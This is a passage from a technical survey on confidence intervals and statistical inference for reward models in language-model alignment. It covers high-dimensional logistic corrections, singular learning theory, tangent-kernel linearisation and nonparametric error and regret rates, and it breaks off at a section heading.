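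Sur and colleagues derive the same threshold geometrically. The reward differences that a head can assign to n pairs form a p-dimensional subspace of an n-dimensional space. A perfect fit exists if this subspace enters the region where all n differences have the right sign. In random intersections, that region behaves like a subspace of dimension n/2. Two random subspaces meet beyond the origin when their dimensions add up to more than n, so a perfect fit appears once p exceeds n/2.

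When choices do depend on the features, a perfect fit becomes easier because there are fewer surprising choices to accommodate. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, give the exact threshold for normal features. The maximum exists, with probability tending to one, when κ is below

h(γ) = min over t of E[ max(Z − tV, 0)² ],

and fails to exist when κ is above it. Here Z is standard normal and V is an independent variable with density 2σ(γv) times the standard normal density. With no signal, V is standard normal too, t = 0 is the best choice, and h = 1/2. As γ grows, V is almost always positive, a large t makes the expectation small, and the threshold falls towards zero. At γ² = 5 it is about 0.33, so a head needs roughly three comparisons per feature. Simulations with 4,000 observations closely matched the predicted curve.

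Beyond the threshold, both the estimate and the correction fail. *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2023) points out that the three equations have no unique solution there. A network with billions of trained weights is far beyond any such threshold, so the correction is of no use for it.

### Real reward heads

The table applies the theory to three heads. The first is the PRISM head that Liu and colleagues fitted to 33,845 training pairs using OPT-1.3B features. The second combines the 8,192 features of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with the 62,000 pairs of UltraFeedback, and the third combines 4,096 features with the 26 million pairs of Skywork-Reward-V2.

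| Features p | Pairs n | p/n | p^(3/2)/n | p²/n | Inflation α | Coverage of a nominal 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 33,845 | 0.06 | 2.7 | 124 | 1.09 | 93% |
| 8,192 | 62,000 | 0.13 | 12 | 1,082 | 1.25 | 90% |
| 4,096 | 26 million | 0.00016 | 0.01 | 0.65 | 1.0002 | 95% |

The last two columns assume normal features, independent comparisons, a fit that reaches the maximum, and γ² = 5. For the first two heads they interpolate between the classical limit and the results at κ = 0.1 and 0.2. The coverage is for the reward difference of a new pair from the same population. Its estimate is α times the true difference plus noise of variance κs², while the classical formula reports a variance of about λ. The coverage is therefore the probability that a standard normal variable lies within

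± 1.96 √( λ / ((α − 1)²γ² + κs²) ).

At κ = 0.1, for example, the limits are ±1.71 and the coverage is 91%.

The PRISM head has a modest shortfall, which agrees with simulations by Yadlowsky and colleagues. In those simulations, classical 90% intervals began to lose coverage once κ passed 0.05, meaning fewer than 20 observations per feature. The head's true κ is probably higher than 0.06, because pairs built from the same prompt overlap. Four answers make six pairs, but only three of the feature differences are linearly independent.

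With 8,192 features and 62,000 pairs, the classical interval misses the true value twice as often as it should. This head is still well short of the existence threshold. It would reach the threshold if γ were about 7, which corresponds to annotators who agree with one another about 89% of the time. Human annotators rarely agree that often, but UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4, and a single consistent judge can be much less noisy than a group of people.

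The head trained on 26 million pairs needs no correction for single comparisons, even though its p²/n is 0.65 and Portnoy's condition requires a value near zero. The condition limits the bias described by the inflation factor α. At γ² = 5, α − 1 is about 1.3κ when κ is small. For a single pair this bias is minor, because the standard error is of order √κ, which is much larger. The bias matters more for averages, such as the mean reward gap between the truly better and the truly worse answer over a large set of prompts. Averaging shrinks the standard error to the order of 1/√n but doesn't reduce the inflation, so the bias is about 0.65 p/√n standard errors, which vanishes only if p²/n does.

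For the third head, this bias is half a standard error and lowers the coverage of a 95% interval for the average to about 92%. For the PRISM head, it is about seven standard errors, so the interval would almost never contain the true average. Coverage at a p²/n of 124 can therefore be 93% for single pairs but almost zero for this kind of average.

### Computing the correction

Solving the equations requires γ, which depends on the unknown w. To estimate γ, Sur and Candès take smaller and smaller random subsamples until a perfect fit appears about half the time. They then read γ off the existence curve at that subsample size's ratio of features to data points. This works well in their simulations but involves solving many linear programs.

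Yadlowsky and colleagues replace the search with a formula. They observe that the equations can use the variance of the *estimated* log-odds on new data, η² = α²γ² + κs², in place of γ². One could measure η² by refitting the head n times, leaving out one comparison each time, but a good approximation needs only the original fit. Let yᵢ be 1 if the first answer won comparison i and 0 otherwise, let pᵢ be the fitted probability that it wins, and let hᵢ = zᵢᵀ(nÎ)⁻¹zᵢ. The reward difference predicted without comparison i is approximately

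Sᵢ = ŵ·zᵢ − hᵢ(yᵢ − pᵢ) / (1 − pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)hᵢ).

The variance of the Sᵢ estimates η². Solving the three equations with this value gives α and s, and the corrected 95% interval for a reward difference follows from the theorem of Zhao and colleagues, which covers any weighted sum of coefficients:

(1/α) ( ŵ·z ± 1.96 s √( zᵀΣ⁻¹z / n ) ).

Here Σ is the covariance of the feature differences. The inverse of the sample covariance overestimates Σ⁻¹ when p is large, and multiplying it by 1 − κ removes the excess.

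In a simulation with 800 correlated features and 4,000 observations, Zhao and colleagues found that corrected 95% intervals with estimated constants covered a coefficient 94.8% of the time. The correction can also shorten the interval, because it divides by α. At κ = 0.1 and γ² = 5, the reported standard error of a coefficient averages about 3.10, and the corrected standard error is 2.87. Overfitting causes both the bias and part of the variance, so removing it improves both coverage and precision.

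Yadlowsky and colleagues also applied the method to medical records. With 20 predictors and 136 patients, they estimated that the log-odds of heart disease were inflated by 40%. For one held-out patient who did not have heart disease, the entire classical interval for the probability of disease was above 99.8%.

For a reward head, the main extra work would be inverting one matrix with a few thousand rows. However, the method assumes an ordinary logistic regression, so it doesn't cover the product of reward and annotator rationality in the model of Liu and colleagues, or dependence between pairs from the same ranking. A developer also can't avoid the formulas by resampling the comparisons with the standard bootstrap, because it fails at the same aspect ratios.

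### Whether language-model features resemble normal ones

The proofs require normally distributed features, which a language model's final layer is not designed to produce. Feature differences meet part of this requirement automatically, because z has mean zero and a symmetric distribution if the order of the two answers is random. Correlation between features is not a problem, but the shape of the distribution once the correlations are removed is uncertain.

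Evidence from other non-normal data is encouraging. Sur and Candès repeated their experiment with simulated genetic variants, which take only the values 0, 1 and 2, and again found an inflation of about 1.499. Zhao and colleagues obtained accurate coverage with correlated variants at κ = 0.29. The closest match to a reward head in size is a real dataset that Yadlowsky and colleagues took from the UK Biobank, with 1,855 genetic variants and 10,134 people, half of whom had glaucoma. Most of the variants were picked at random and had no known link to the disease, so the p-values should have been close to uniform. The corrected p-values were, but the classical ones were not.

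Genetic variants are bounded, though, and the glaucoma study chose random variants that were far apart on the genome and so nearly independent. Language-model features could depart from normality in a way these tests don't cover. Once correlations are removed, the length of a normal vector with 2,048 entries has a standard deviation of only about 1.6% of its mean. The length of a feature difference z probably varies more, because z is short for two near-identical answers and long for a refusal paired with a long essay.

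Theory for such cases is less complete. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extends the threshold to elliptical distributions, which include normal vectors multiplied by a random factor. *An Adaptively Resized Parametric Bootstrap for Inference in High-dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2022) replaces the formulas with simulations from a shrunken estimate and tests intervals on features whose scale changes from one entry to the next.

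A developer can check a particular network directly by keeping the real feature differences, choosing a plausible w, drawing artificial choices from the Bradley-Terry model, refitting the head, and counting how often the interval contains the known reward differences. With a few thousand features, this takes little compute, and it would give better evidence about that network than an analogy with genetics.

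### Whether most of the features matter

Another reply accepts the theory but disputes the value of p. The 2,048 entries of a feature vector are highly correlated, and a small number of directions may account for most of their variance. Statisticians summarise this with an effective dimension. If the covariance matrix has eigenvalues e₁, e₂, …, and μ is the strength of a penalty on large weights, then

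effective dimension = Σ eⱼ / (eⱼ + μ).

A direction adds about one to the effective dimension when eⱼ is far above μ, and almost nothing when eⱼ is far below it. For example, if the eigenvalues fall off as 1/j² and μ = 0.0001, the 2,048 features have an effective dimension of about 152. With 33,845 pairs, this lowers the aspect ratio from 0.06 to 0.0045 and the squared dimension divided by n from 124 to 0.7.

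The argument fails for a head fitted without a penalty. Zhao and colleagues' result for correlated features is exact in finite samples, and it applies however quickly the eigenvalues fall, as long as none is zero. Shrinking a feature by a factor of a million makes its fitted weight a million times larger and leaves every fitted score unchanged. Maximum likelihood therefore uses all p degrees of freedom, even in directions where the features hardly vary.

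Most heads in practice have some penalty. *RewardUQ*, for example, penalises each small network head for moving away from its initial weights. Stopping the optimiser early has a similar effect, and probably did for the PRISM head. For such heads the relevant dimension is the effective dimension, and the inflation that Sur and Candès describe may be small or even reversed. Theory in the proportional regime also exists for penalised logistic regression, but Yadlowsky and colleagues note that it relies more on features being uncorrelated and equally variable. Unlike in the unpenalised case, the results depend on the shape of the covariance.

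The penalty also biases the weights, multiplying the weight in direction j by roughly eⱼ/(eⱼ + μ). In the example above, this halves the weight in the 100th direction and removes 99% of it in the 1,000th. The classical interval leaves out this bias, so its coverage depends on whether annotators' preferences lie mainly in the directions where answers vary most. A developer can keep the penalised score and report the corrected interval from an unpenalised fit beside it. In simulations by Yadlowsky and colleagues, such intervals contained the best penalised prediction more often than their nominal level.

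A direction in which the features vary little can still matter to annotators. Suppose annotators care whether citations are genuine, but the features differ only slightly between genuine and fake ones. A penalised head would shrink the weight on that direction almost to zero, and its interval for the reward difference would be narrow and centred on a value that is much too small.

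## The view that a fully trained network has no parameter to which the theorem applies

The classical interval and its high-dimensional correction both require frozen features. When a developer trains the whole network on the comparisons, a theorem about the estimate has to cover billions of weights at once. On this view, there is no parameter for such a theorem to describe, because the likelihood has no maximum, no single set of weights is the true one, and two training runs on the same data produce different reward functions.

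### Training without an endpoint

A network with 7 billion weights and 62,000 training pairs has about 113,000 weights per pair. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) cites experiments in which overparameterized networks easily fit random labels, so noise in human choices does not prevent the network from fitting them. Only identical pairs with opposite labels would, and most pairs appear once. Once the network ranks every pair as labeled, the likelihood has no maximum, just as for a linear head with too few comparisons per feature.

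Suppose that 60% of people would prefer the first of two answers, so that the true reward difference d is 0.405, but the dataset holds a single vote, for the first answer. If the network can set this difference without disturbing other pairs, its loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵈ), which falls towards zero as d grows and has no minimum. With very small gradient steps from d = 0, the difference after training time t (the sum of the step sizes) solves

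d + eᵈ = t + 1.

| Training time t | Estimated d | Implied chance of winning | Half-width of the 95% Wald interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 90% | 6.5 |
| 100 | 4.57 | 99% | 19 |
| 1,000 | 6.90 | 99.9% | 62 |

The estimate and its interval both depend on when the developer stops training. The interval widens with training because the formula assigns little information to a choice that the model predicts with near certainty. It contains 0.405 every time, but it also contains every other plausible value.

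A penalty of (μ/2)d² restores a finite optimum, at d = 1.63 for μ = 0.1 and d = 3.36 for μ = 0.01, so the estimate depends on the developer's choice of μ. In a real network the pairs share weights, so the growing scores spread to other answers in a way that also depends on the optimiser. Developers who stop after one pass through the data avoid the worst of the inflation, but their estimate is only the point where training stopped. The theorem describes an estimate at a maximum, and without the penalty no maximum exists.

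### Many weights for one function

Swapping two hidden units, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves a network's output unchanged. A layer of ten units therefore has 3,628,800 equivalent orderings. These orderings alone would be a minor problem, since a statistician could study the estimate near one of them. Rescaling the weights is a bigger problem because it is continuous, so equivalent settings of the weights can be arbitrarily close together.

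A network with one hidden unit might compute the score a·max(0, bx). For positive b and x this is abx, so a = 2 and b = 3 give the same function as a = 6 and b = 1. The gradient of the score with respect to (a, b) is (bx, ax), and the Fisher information is a multiple of the matrix with rows (b², ab) and (ab, a²). Its determinant is a²b² − a²b² = 0. A small move in the direction (a, −b) leaves the score unchanged to first order, and no number of comparisons can determine the weights along that direction.

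Here the true Fisher information is itself singular. This is a separate problem from having too little data to make the estimated information matrix of a large network invertible, which more comparisons would fix. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) gives the standard definition, in which a model is regular if different parameters always give different distributions and the Fisher information is positive definite everywhere, and singular otherwise. According to *The Loss Kernel* (2025), networks of virtually any architecture are singular. For feedforward ReLU networks, Murfet and colleagues show that the information matrix is degenerate at every nontrivial setting of the weights.

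Fixing b = 1 by convention would remove the redundancy in the one-unit example, but no such convention works everywhere in a larger network. If a unit's outgoing weight is zero, for instance, its incoming weights can take any values without changing the network's output.

### Different seeds, different rewards

A training run also depends on its random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. Suppose a reward is a weighted sum of two features, length and number of citations, and the two answers in every training pair differ by the same amount in both features. The comparisons then determine only the sum of the two weights, say 2, and every gradient step changes both weights equally. A run that starts at (1, −1) ends at (2, 0), and a run that starts at (−1, 1) ends at (0, 2). Both models have the same accuracy on test pairs of this kind. But if one answer is longer than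 another and has the same number of citations, the first model gives the longer answer a higher score, while the second gives both the same score.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found the same pattern in real reward models. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion weights, changing only the seed. They then fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. On a dialogue task, the largest models averaged 69.2% accuracy with a standard deviation of only 0.6 points. Yet two reward models with different pretraining seeds picked different winners from the same 16 answers more than half the time, and larger models did not remove this disagreement. Random picks would differ 94% of the time.

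Reward heads can disagree even when they share frozen features. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten linear heads, each with 2,048 weights, on one shared network. The variance of their scores for an answer ranged from 3 to 14 (a standard deviation of 1.7 to 3.7). Fitting a head is a concave maximization problem, so ten heads trained to a unique maximum would agree exactly. Their spread must come partly from incomplete training, and some of it may be a harmless constant offset between the heads' scores.

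The inverse Fisher information describes only how an exact maximum of the likelihood varies with the data. Some developers measure the remaining variation by training the model with several random seeds.

### Where the quadratic expansion fails

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory replaces the normal limit in models with redundant parameters. A two-parameter product model is enough to show why a replacement is necessary. Let the reward difference be abz, where z is a known feature difference, and suppose that people are in fact indifferent, so that ab = 0. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's choice probabilities are from the true ones, is approximately

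K(a, b) = a²b² E[z²] / 8

when ab is small. It is zero along both axes, which cross at the origin.

The classical proof inverts the matrix of second derivatives of the log-likelihood at the true parameters. At the origin, every second derivative of a²b² is zero, so the matrix can't be inverted, and the estimates of a and b don't settle into a normal distribution around any point. If the estimated product is 0.02, the weights could be 0.2 and 0.1, or 20 and 0.001.

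Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, measures volume instead of curvature. Pick parameters at random from the prior and ask how likely they are to give a divergence below a small number t. As t shrinks, this probability behaves like

t^λ (log 1/t)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient and m is its multiplicity. To find them, one changes coordinates until K is a product of even powers u₁^(2k₁) u₂^(2k₂)… and the prior density is a product of powers u₁^(h₁) u₂^(h₂)…, up to positive factors. A theorem by Heisuke Hironaka guarantees that such coordinates exist. In these coordinates, λ is the smallest value of (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ), and m is the number of coordinates that attain it.

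The product model already has this form, with k₁ = k₂ = 1 and, for a uniform prior, h₁ = h₂ = 0. Both ratios are 1/2, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. A regular model with p parameters has λ = p/2 and m = 1, so one with two parameters would have λ = 1. In the unit square, the product model's condition a²b² < 0.0001 holds on 5.6% of the area, while the regular model's condition a² + b² < 0.0001 holds on 0.008%.

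Two results follow for a Bayesian who averages predictions over the whole posterior. With Lₙ as the average negative log-likelihood at a true parameter θ₀, the negative log of the marginal likelihood, which scores how well the model as a whole explains the data, is approximately

nLₙ(θ₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n.

The average divergence between predicted and true choice probabilities is about λ/n. In this case it is 1/(2n), half the value for a regular two-parameter model.

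### What the theory gives for intervals

Singular learning theory shows why a network with billions of weights can predict well, since λ may be far below p/2. It does not give a standard error for a particular reward difference, because λ/n is a divergence averaged over comparisons. An average divergence of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.28 in reward differences near zero, but a developer can't tell from the average which answers have the larger errors.

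Even the average is hard to evaluate. With 62,000 comparisons, λ would have to be below 620 for the average divergence to be below 0.01, but the general bound λ ≤ p/2 only guarantees that λ is at most 3.5 billion for a network with 7 billion weights. Sharper bounds exist for small architectures. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives some, assuming that the network can reproduce the truth exactly.

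The theory also describes a posterior distribution, whereas developers run gradient descent once. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) lists the connection between the posterior and gradient descent as an open question.

Murfet and colleagues tested part of the theory on small networks with three inputs. They froze the early layers and sampled from the posterior of the last ones. These samples predicted better than the single most probable weights, and Laplace approximations had errors at least ten times as large as those of the other approximations. The experiment measured prediction error, not coverage, but it gives a reason not to extend the Laplace interval for a linear head to several trained layers.

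### Inference about the function

The main reply is that nobody needs an interval for a weight. In the one-unit example, the gradient of the score is (bx, ax) and the undetermined direction is (a, −b). Their inner product is abx − abx = 0, so uncertainty along that direction does not affect the score. In the product model, c = ab is an ordinary logistic regression coefficient. Its estimate is asymptotically normal, and the classical interval for the reward difference cz is valid even though a and b have no usable intervals.

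This argument doesn't work for every singular model. Suppose the reward difference is instead a·tanh(bz), again with a true value of zero. If a = 0, then b can be anything, and each b gives the curve a different shape. Maximum likelihood in effect selects the shape that best fits the noise. The estimated reward is then distributed like the winner among many correlated normal variables, and that distribution is not normal. Murfet and colleagues state more generally that the average error of maximum likelihood is C/n, where C comes from the maximum of a Gaussian process and is usually larger than λ.

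Analyzing the network's function instead of its parameters also doesn't solve the problems of the missing maximum and the dependence on random seeds. A method that handles both has to describe the training procedure as well as the model.

### Linearising the network

The best-known attempt approximates the network by a straight-line expansion around its initial weights θ₀ (now the start of training, not the truth):

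r(x; θ) ≈ r(x; θ₀) + g(x) · (θ − θ₀), where g(x) = ∇r(x; θ₀).

Here x is the whole input. The gradient g(x) acts as a vector of fixed features, one per weight. The inner products g(x) · g(x′) form the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one input changes the score of another.

The expansion becomes more accurate as the network gets wider. In a two-layer network with m hidden units and outputs scaled by 1/√m, a coordinated change of only about 1/√m in each unit's weights can change the score by 1. In the limit of infinite width, the kernel stays constant during training, which is called lazy training.

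For numerical labels with noise variance s² and a penalty μ on movement away from θ₀, the fitted score has a closed form:

r̂(x) = r₀(x) + k(x)ᵀ (K + nμI)⁻¹ (y − r₀).

Here r₀ is the initial network, K is the matrix of kernel values between training inputs, and k(x) is the vector of kernel values between x and each training input. The sampling variance is s² times the squared length of (K + nμI)⁻¹k(x). The calculation needs a matrix with 62,000 rows instead of 7 billion.

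However, this variance can be misleading where data are scarce. In a direction where the training gradients have average squared size e, the variance is proportional to e/(e + μ)². It rises as e falls towards μ, then falls to zero as e approaches zero. If the training data carry no information about an input, the score stays at its random initial value and the sampling variance is zero. The whole error is then bias, and an interval built from the variance alone has zero width.

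### Intervals for random-feature networks

In *Asymptotic normality and confidence intervals for derivatives of 2-layers neural network*, Shen and Bellec proved a limit theorem for an overparameterized but only partly trained network. The first layer's random weights stay fixed, and a ridge penalty makes the fit of the second layer unique. The numbers of observations, inputs and hidden units all grow in proportion. The inputs are independent normal variables, and the labels follow a linear function xᵀβ plus noise, with or without a random nonlinear disturbance.

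The theorem concerns β, the linear effect of each input. Shen and Bellec average the derivatives of the trained network over the training data, with weights, and add a correction for having used the same data twice. The 95% interval for βⱼ becomes

( Xⱼᵀ(y − ŷ) − T ± 1.96 ‖y − ŷ‖ ) / trace(I − H).

Here Xⱼ is the column of values of input j, ŷ is the vector of fitted labels, H is the matrix that turns labels into fitted labels, and T is the correction computed from the network. The denominator is the number of residual degrees of freedom. The result holds for all but a vanishing share of the inputs.

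The length of the interval shows double descent. It grows as the network widens, then shrinks again once the network is wide enough to fit the data exactly. In many of the settings studied, an infinitely wide network gives the shortest interval, so overparameterization by itself doesn't rule out valid inference.

Shen and Bellec cover only the linear part, though, because random-feature networks can learn little else when the sample grows only in proportion to the number of inputs. In a reward model, the linear part would correspond to the average effect of one input on the score. An interval for the full reward difference between two answers would also have to account for the nonlinear part.

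### A bound for trained nonlinear networks

Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori (2025), in *Pointwise confidence estimation in the non-linear ℓ²-regularized least squares*, allow every layer to train. They fit numerical labels with normal noise of standard deviation s, add a penalty μ on the squared weights, and require only that training ends at a local minimum. Write g for the gradient of the prediction at the fitted weights θ̂, and L for half the mean squared error. With probability at least 1 − δ,

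|r̂(x) − E r̂(x)| ≤ s √( (π²/2) log(2/δ) · E[gᵀMg] / n ) + a remainder of order 1/n,

M = (∇²L + μI)⁻¹ ( (1/n) Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ ) (∇²L + μI)⁻¹.

The proof relies on how far the fitted weights move when the noise in one label changes slightly. At a local minimum, differentiation shows that this movement is (1/n)(∇²L + μI)⁻¹gᵢ. Summing the squared effects on the prediction gives M. The penalty ensures that the inverse exists even when there are more weights than observations. At δ = 0.05 the multiplier is 4.27 instead of the classical 1.96, because the guarantee doesn't rely on a limit.

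The bound was tested at a nominal level of 99% on networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 units. The table gives the share of test inputs at which the interval contained the true function's value.

| Training examples | Bound, 10 inputs | Bootstrap, 10 inputs | Bound, 100 inputs | Bootstrap, 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.6% | 62.3% | 84.4% | 31.2% |
| 1,000 | 89.8% | 56.6% | 79.6% | 42.2% |
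| 10,000 | 96.0% | 82.8% | 96.0% | 59.2% |
| 20,000 | 89.6% | 83.0% | 94.4% | 60.8% |

The bound did much better than the bootstrap, but the bootstrap was at a disadvantage because it used only ten refits. Even the full range of ten independent draws contains an eleventh draw only 82% of the time.

The bound itself usually fell short of 99%. It limits the distance between a prediction and its average over repeated samples, not the distance to the true function, so bias can push the true function outside the interval. Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori also set two constants in the remainder to 1 without estimating them.

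A more basic obstacle for reward models is that the proof differentiates with respect to the noise in a label, but a choice between two answers is either 0 or 1. The paper notes that its method does not apply to such noise. The method also requires a lot of computation. The experiments allowed up to 1,000 solver steps per interval, each taking about as much computation as a gradient over the whole training set.

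### The distance to practical reward models

Lazy training is far from current practice. *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (Zhu, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof, with explicit widths, that gradient training of a two-layer network converges in the lazy regime. The theorem requires at least 2.5 quadrillion hidden units for 16 data points and at least 10 quadrillion for 32. Much smaller networks may still stay close to their linearisation, since these widths are sufficient but not necessary, but the theorem does not cover them.

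The distinction between lazy and feature-learning networks may also be too sharp. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2025) reports experiments with wide networks in which each hidden unit moves less as width grows, but the combined movement of the last hidden layer does not vanish. The paper also proves that this layer's activations change during training. The tangent kernel can therefore stay nearly constant while the features that feed a linear head change, so evidence of lazy training doesn't justify using the head's standard errors.

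Many developers train only a low-rank correction to each weight matrix. They freeze the pretrained matrix W and learn W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices. This reduces the number of trained weights, but the model is still not regular, because BA is a larger version of the product ab. Replacing B with BC and A with C⁻¹A, for any invertible C, leaves BA unchanged. At rank 16, each correction has 256 redundant directions. A network with 128 matrices of size 4,096 by 4,096 would have 16.8 million trained weights, or 271 for each of 62,000 comparisons.

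The random seed also matters. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that benchmark scores from low-rank runs differing only in the initial A and the order of the data varied about twice as much as the sampling error of a 1,000-item test would suggest. If both sources of error are normal and the standard deviation from the seed is twice that from sampling, a 95% interval that ignores the seed contains the average over seeds only 62% of the time. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) also found large effects in fine-tuned language models. On one task, accuracy across five seeds had a standard deviation of more than four points (a variance of 18.2). Both papers measured accuracy, not intervals for rewards.

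Linearisation is most defensible around the pretrained weights instead of random ones, because a short fine-tuning run may move the weights so little that the gradients at the pretrained network serve as fixed features. A developer can check this by comparing the fine-tuned model's scores on held-out answers with the linear prediction r(x; θ₀) + g(x) · (θ̂ − θ₀). Close agreement would justify the linear formula near those answers, but the interval would still need to allow for bias. The interval would also be conditional on one pretrained network, and Eisenstein and colleagues point out that uncertainty sets computed from the preference data alone leave out the uncertainty in pretrained representations.

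## The view that inference should target reward functions and averages

A fully trained network has no true weights to recover, but some quantities are well defined whatever network a developer trains. One is the reward function, which assigns a reward to each pair of prompt and answer. Another is an average, such as the share of prompts on which people prefer one language model's answer to another's. On this view, a network is a flexible way to approximate a function, and inference should target the function or the average instead of the weights.

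A reward function is much harder to estimate than an average. Estimates of a function with many inputs improve so slowly with more data that 62,000 comparisons may hardly reduce the error. An average can have an error of order 1/√n and a valid normal interval, even if the network used to estimate it is much less accurate.

### The cost of learning a whole function

Suppose that the reward depends on d features, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and that it has smoothness b, which roughly means that its first b derivatives are bounded. Cut the feature space into cells of side h and fit a separate polynomial in each. The approximation error within a cell is of order hᵇ. There are h⁻ᵈ cells to fit with n comparisons, so the sampling variance is of order h⁻ᵈ/n. The squared error is therefore of order

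h^(2b) + h^(−d)/n.

Smaller cells reduce the first term and increase the second. The best compromise makes them equal, which gives a squared error of order

n^(−2b/(2b+d)).

This is a nonparametric rate, and no method achieves a better exponent over all functions of smoothness b. The table gives the rate for b = 2, with all constants set to 1.

| Features d | Squared error at n = 62,000 | Comparisons needed for a squared error of 0.01 |
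|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 316 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 32,000 |
| 20 | 0.16 | 10¹² |
| 100 | 0.65 | 10⁵² |
| 4,096 | 0.99 | 10²⁰⁵⁰ |

With the 4,096 features of an 8-billion-parameter model, the error stays at 99% of its starting value, so the model learns almost nothing. Real reward models do learn, which suggests that their problem is easier than the worst case. One explanation is that feature vectors lie near a surface of much lower dimension. *Doubly Robust Off-Policy Learning on Low-Dimensional Manifolds by Deep Neural Networks* (2020) proves that the exponent for neural networks then depends on the surface's dimension, called the intrinsic dimension, and not on the number of inputs. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Complexity of Nonparametric Off-Policy Evaluation on Low-Dimensional Manifolds using Deep Networks*, reach a similar conclusion for convolutional networks that estimate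 a policy's expected reward. Neither result gives the intrinsic dimension of a reward model's features. If it were 20, the squared error would fall to 16% of its starting value, but the typical error would still be 40% of its starting value.

### Neural Bradley-Terry regression

Sun and colleagues adapt this theory to reward models. They take the features from a pretrained network as given and replace the linear head with a small network of several layers. The same network scores both answers, so the rate depends on d and not on the 2d features of a pair. They assume that the true reward has smoothness b and that near-certain choices are rare: the probability that an answer's chance of winning is below t must be at most a constant times tᵃ, for some a between 0 and 1. The error in the predicted choice probabilities, measured by a truncated version of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is then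 at most of order

φ · L · log²n, where φ is proportional to n^(−(1+a)b/((1+a)b+d))

and L is the number of layers. At a = 1, the exponent is the standard one from the table. At a = 0 and d = 20, φ falls only to 0.37 instead of 0.16.

The theorem restricts the size of the network. The depth L must lie between a multiple of log n and a multiple of nφ, each layer must have at least the order of nφ units, and the number of non-zero weights must be of order nφ log n. With 62,000 comparisons, 20 dimensions and constants set to 1, that means layers of about 9,900 units but only 109,000 non-zero weights, fewer than two per comparison. A dense network of that width with 16 layers would have about 1.5 billion weights, so nearly all of them would have to be zero, and developers do not train heads this way. The theorem also requires the training loss to be close to the lowest that any network in the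 class can reach.

The result proves that the estimated reward differences converge to the true ones, which no theorem about individual weights could do. But it does not give a usable confidence interval, because even with 20 dimensions, the minimum depth and every unspecified constant set to 1, the bound falls below 1 only above 10⁴³ comparisons. A standard error would not be enough either, because the best trade-off between approximation error and sampling error leaves the two equally large. If the bias equals one standard error, a nominal 95% interval covers the true value 83% of the time.

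Converting probabilities to rewards also magnifies the error, by a factor of 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is a choice probability. The factor is 4 for evenly matched answers and about 101 when one answer wins 99% of the time. Sun and colleagues therefore advise comparing answers with similar rewards. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) responds differently to the same exponential growth, measuring a reward model by how well it reproduces the outcomes of pairwise comparisons instead of by its squared error in rewards.

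Sun and colleagues also consider an easier target, the order of the answers, which is enough for ordinary best-of-N. They prove that a model that agrees closely enough with the annotators usually agrees with the true order. But the proof requires more than 85% agreement with individual annotations. In the logistic simulation with a realistic amount of noise, even the best possible rule agreed with only 77% of the outcomes, so the guarantee would not apply to such data.

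### From reward error to regret

Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, bound the regret: the average true reward lost by picking the answer with the highest estimated reward instead of the best answer. Their idea is that errors do little harm when the best answer is far ahead. They formalise this with a margin condition. For any t below one half, the share of prompts on which the best answer beats a given rival with probability at most ½ + t must be no more than

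c · t^(m/(1−m)), for some m between 0 and 1.

At m = ½, for instance, the share of close contests shrinks in proportion to t. As m approaches 1, close contests disappear. Under this condition,

regret ≤ C · (squared reward error)^(1/(3−2m)),

where the exponent rises from 1/3 without a margin to 1 with a clear one. Their bound on the squared reward error itself is of order n^(−b/(2b+d)), up to logarithms. That is only the square root of the standard rate, so at d = 20 it gives 0.40. The regret bound is then 0.74 without a margin, 0.63 at m = ½ and 0.40 as m approaches 1, again with constants set to 1.

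The exponent in the regret bound can be improved. For any prompt, the regret is at most the estimation error for the best answer plus the error for the chosen one. Averaging over prompts shows that the regret is at most of the order of the root-mean-square error, which gives an exponent of ½ with no margin condition. Treating close and clear contests separately raises the exponent to 1/(2 − m). The bound without a margin falls from 0.74 to 0.63, and at m = ½ it becomes 0.54. Clear preferences still help, whichever estimator is used.

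Luo and colleagues also specify the network:

width = 114 (⌊b⌋+1)² d^(⌊b⌋+1),

depth = 21 (⌊b⌋+1)² n^(d/(2d+4b)) log₂(8n^(d/(2d+4b))), with the logarithm rounded up.

The width does not depend on n, and the depth grows more slowly than √n (apart from the logarithm), so the number of weights eventually falls far below the number of comparisons, but only when n is very large. With b = 2, d = 20 and n = 62,000, the formulas require about 187,000 layers of 8.2 million units each, or some 10¹⁹ weights.

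Their simulations used more ordinary networks, with 64 to about 20 million parameters, trained on 16,384 comparisons with ten input features. Regret fell as the networks grew and then rose again, but a broad range of sizes in between did almost equally well, so the exact size mattered less than the formulas suggest. In a second experiment, they replaced between 10% and 80% of the choice probabilities with values close to one half, and regret rose with the share replaced.

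Luo and colleagues assume a fixed, finite set of possible answers and comparisons that connect all of them well, which limits how far these results carry over to language models. Their simulations had two answers. A language model can write an enormous number of answers, and most of those in a preference dataset appear in only one comparison.

### Correcting an average

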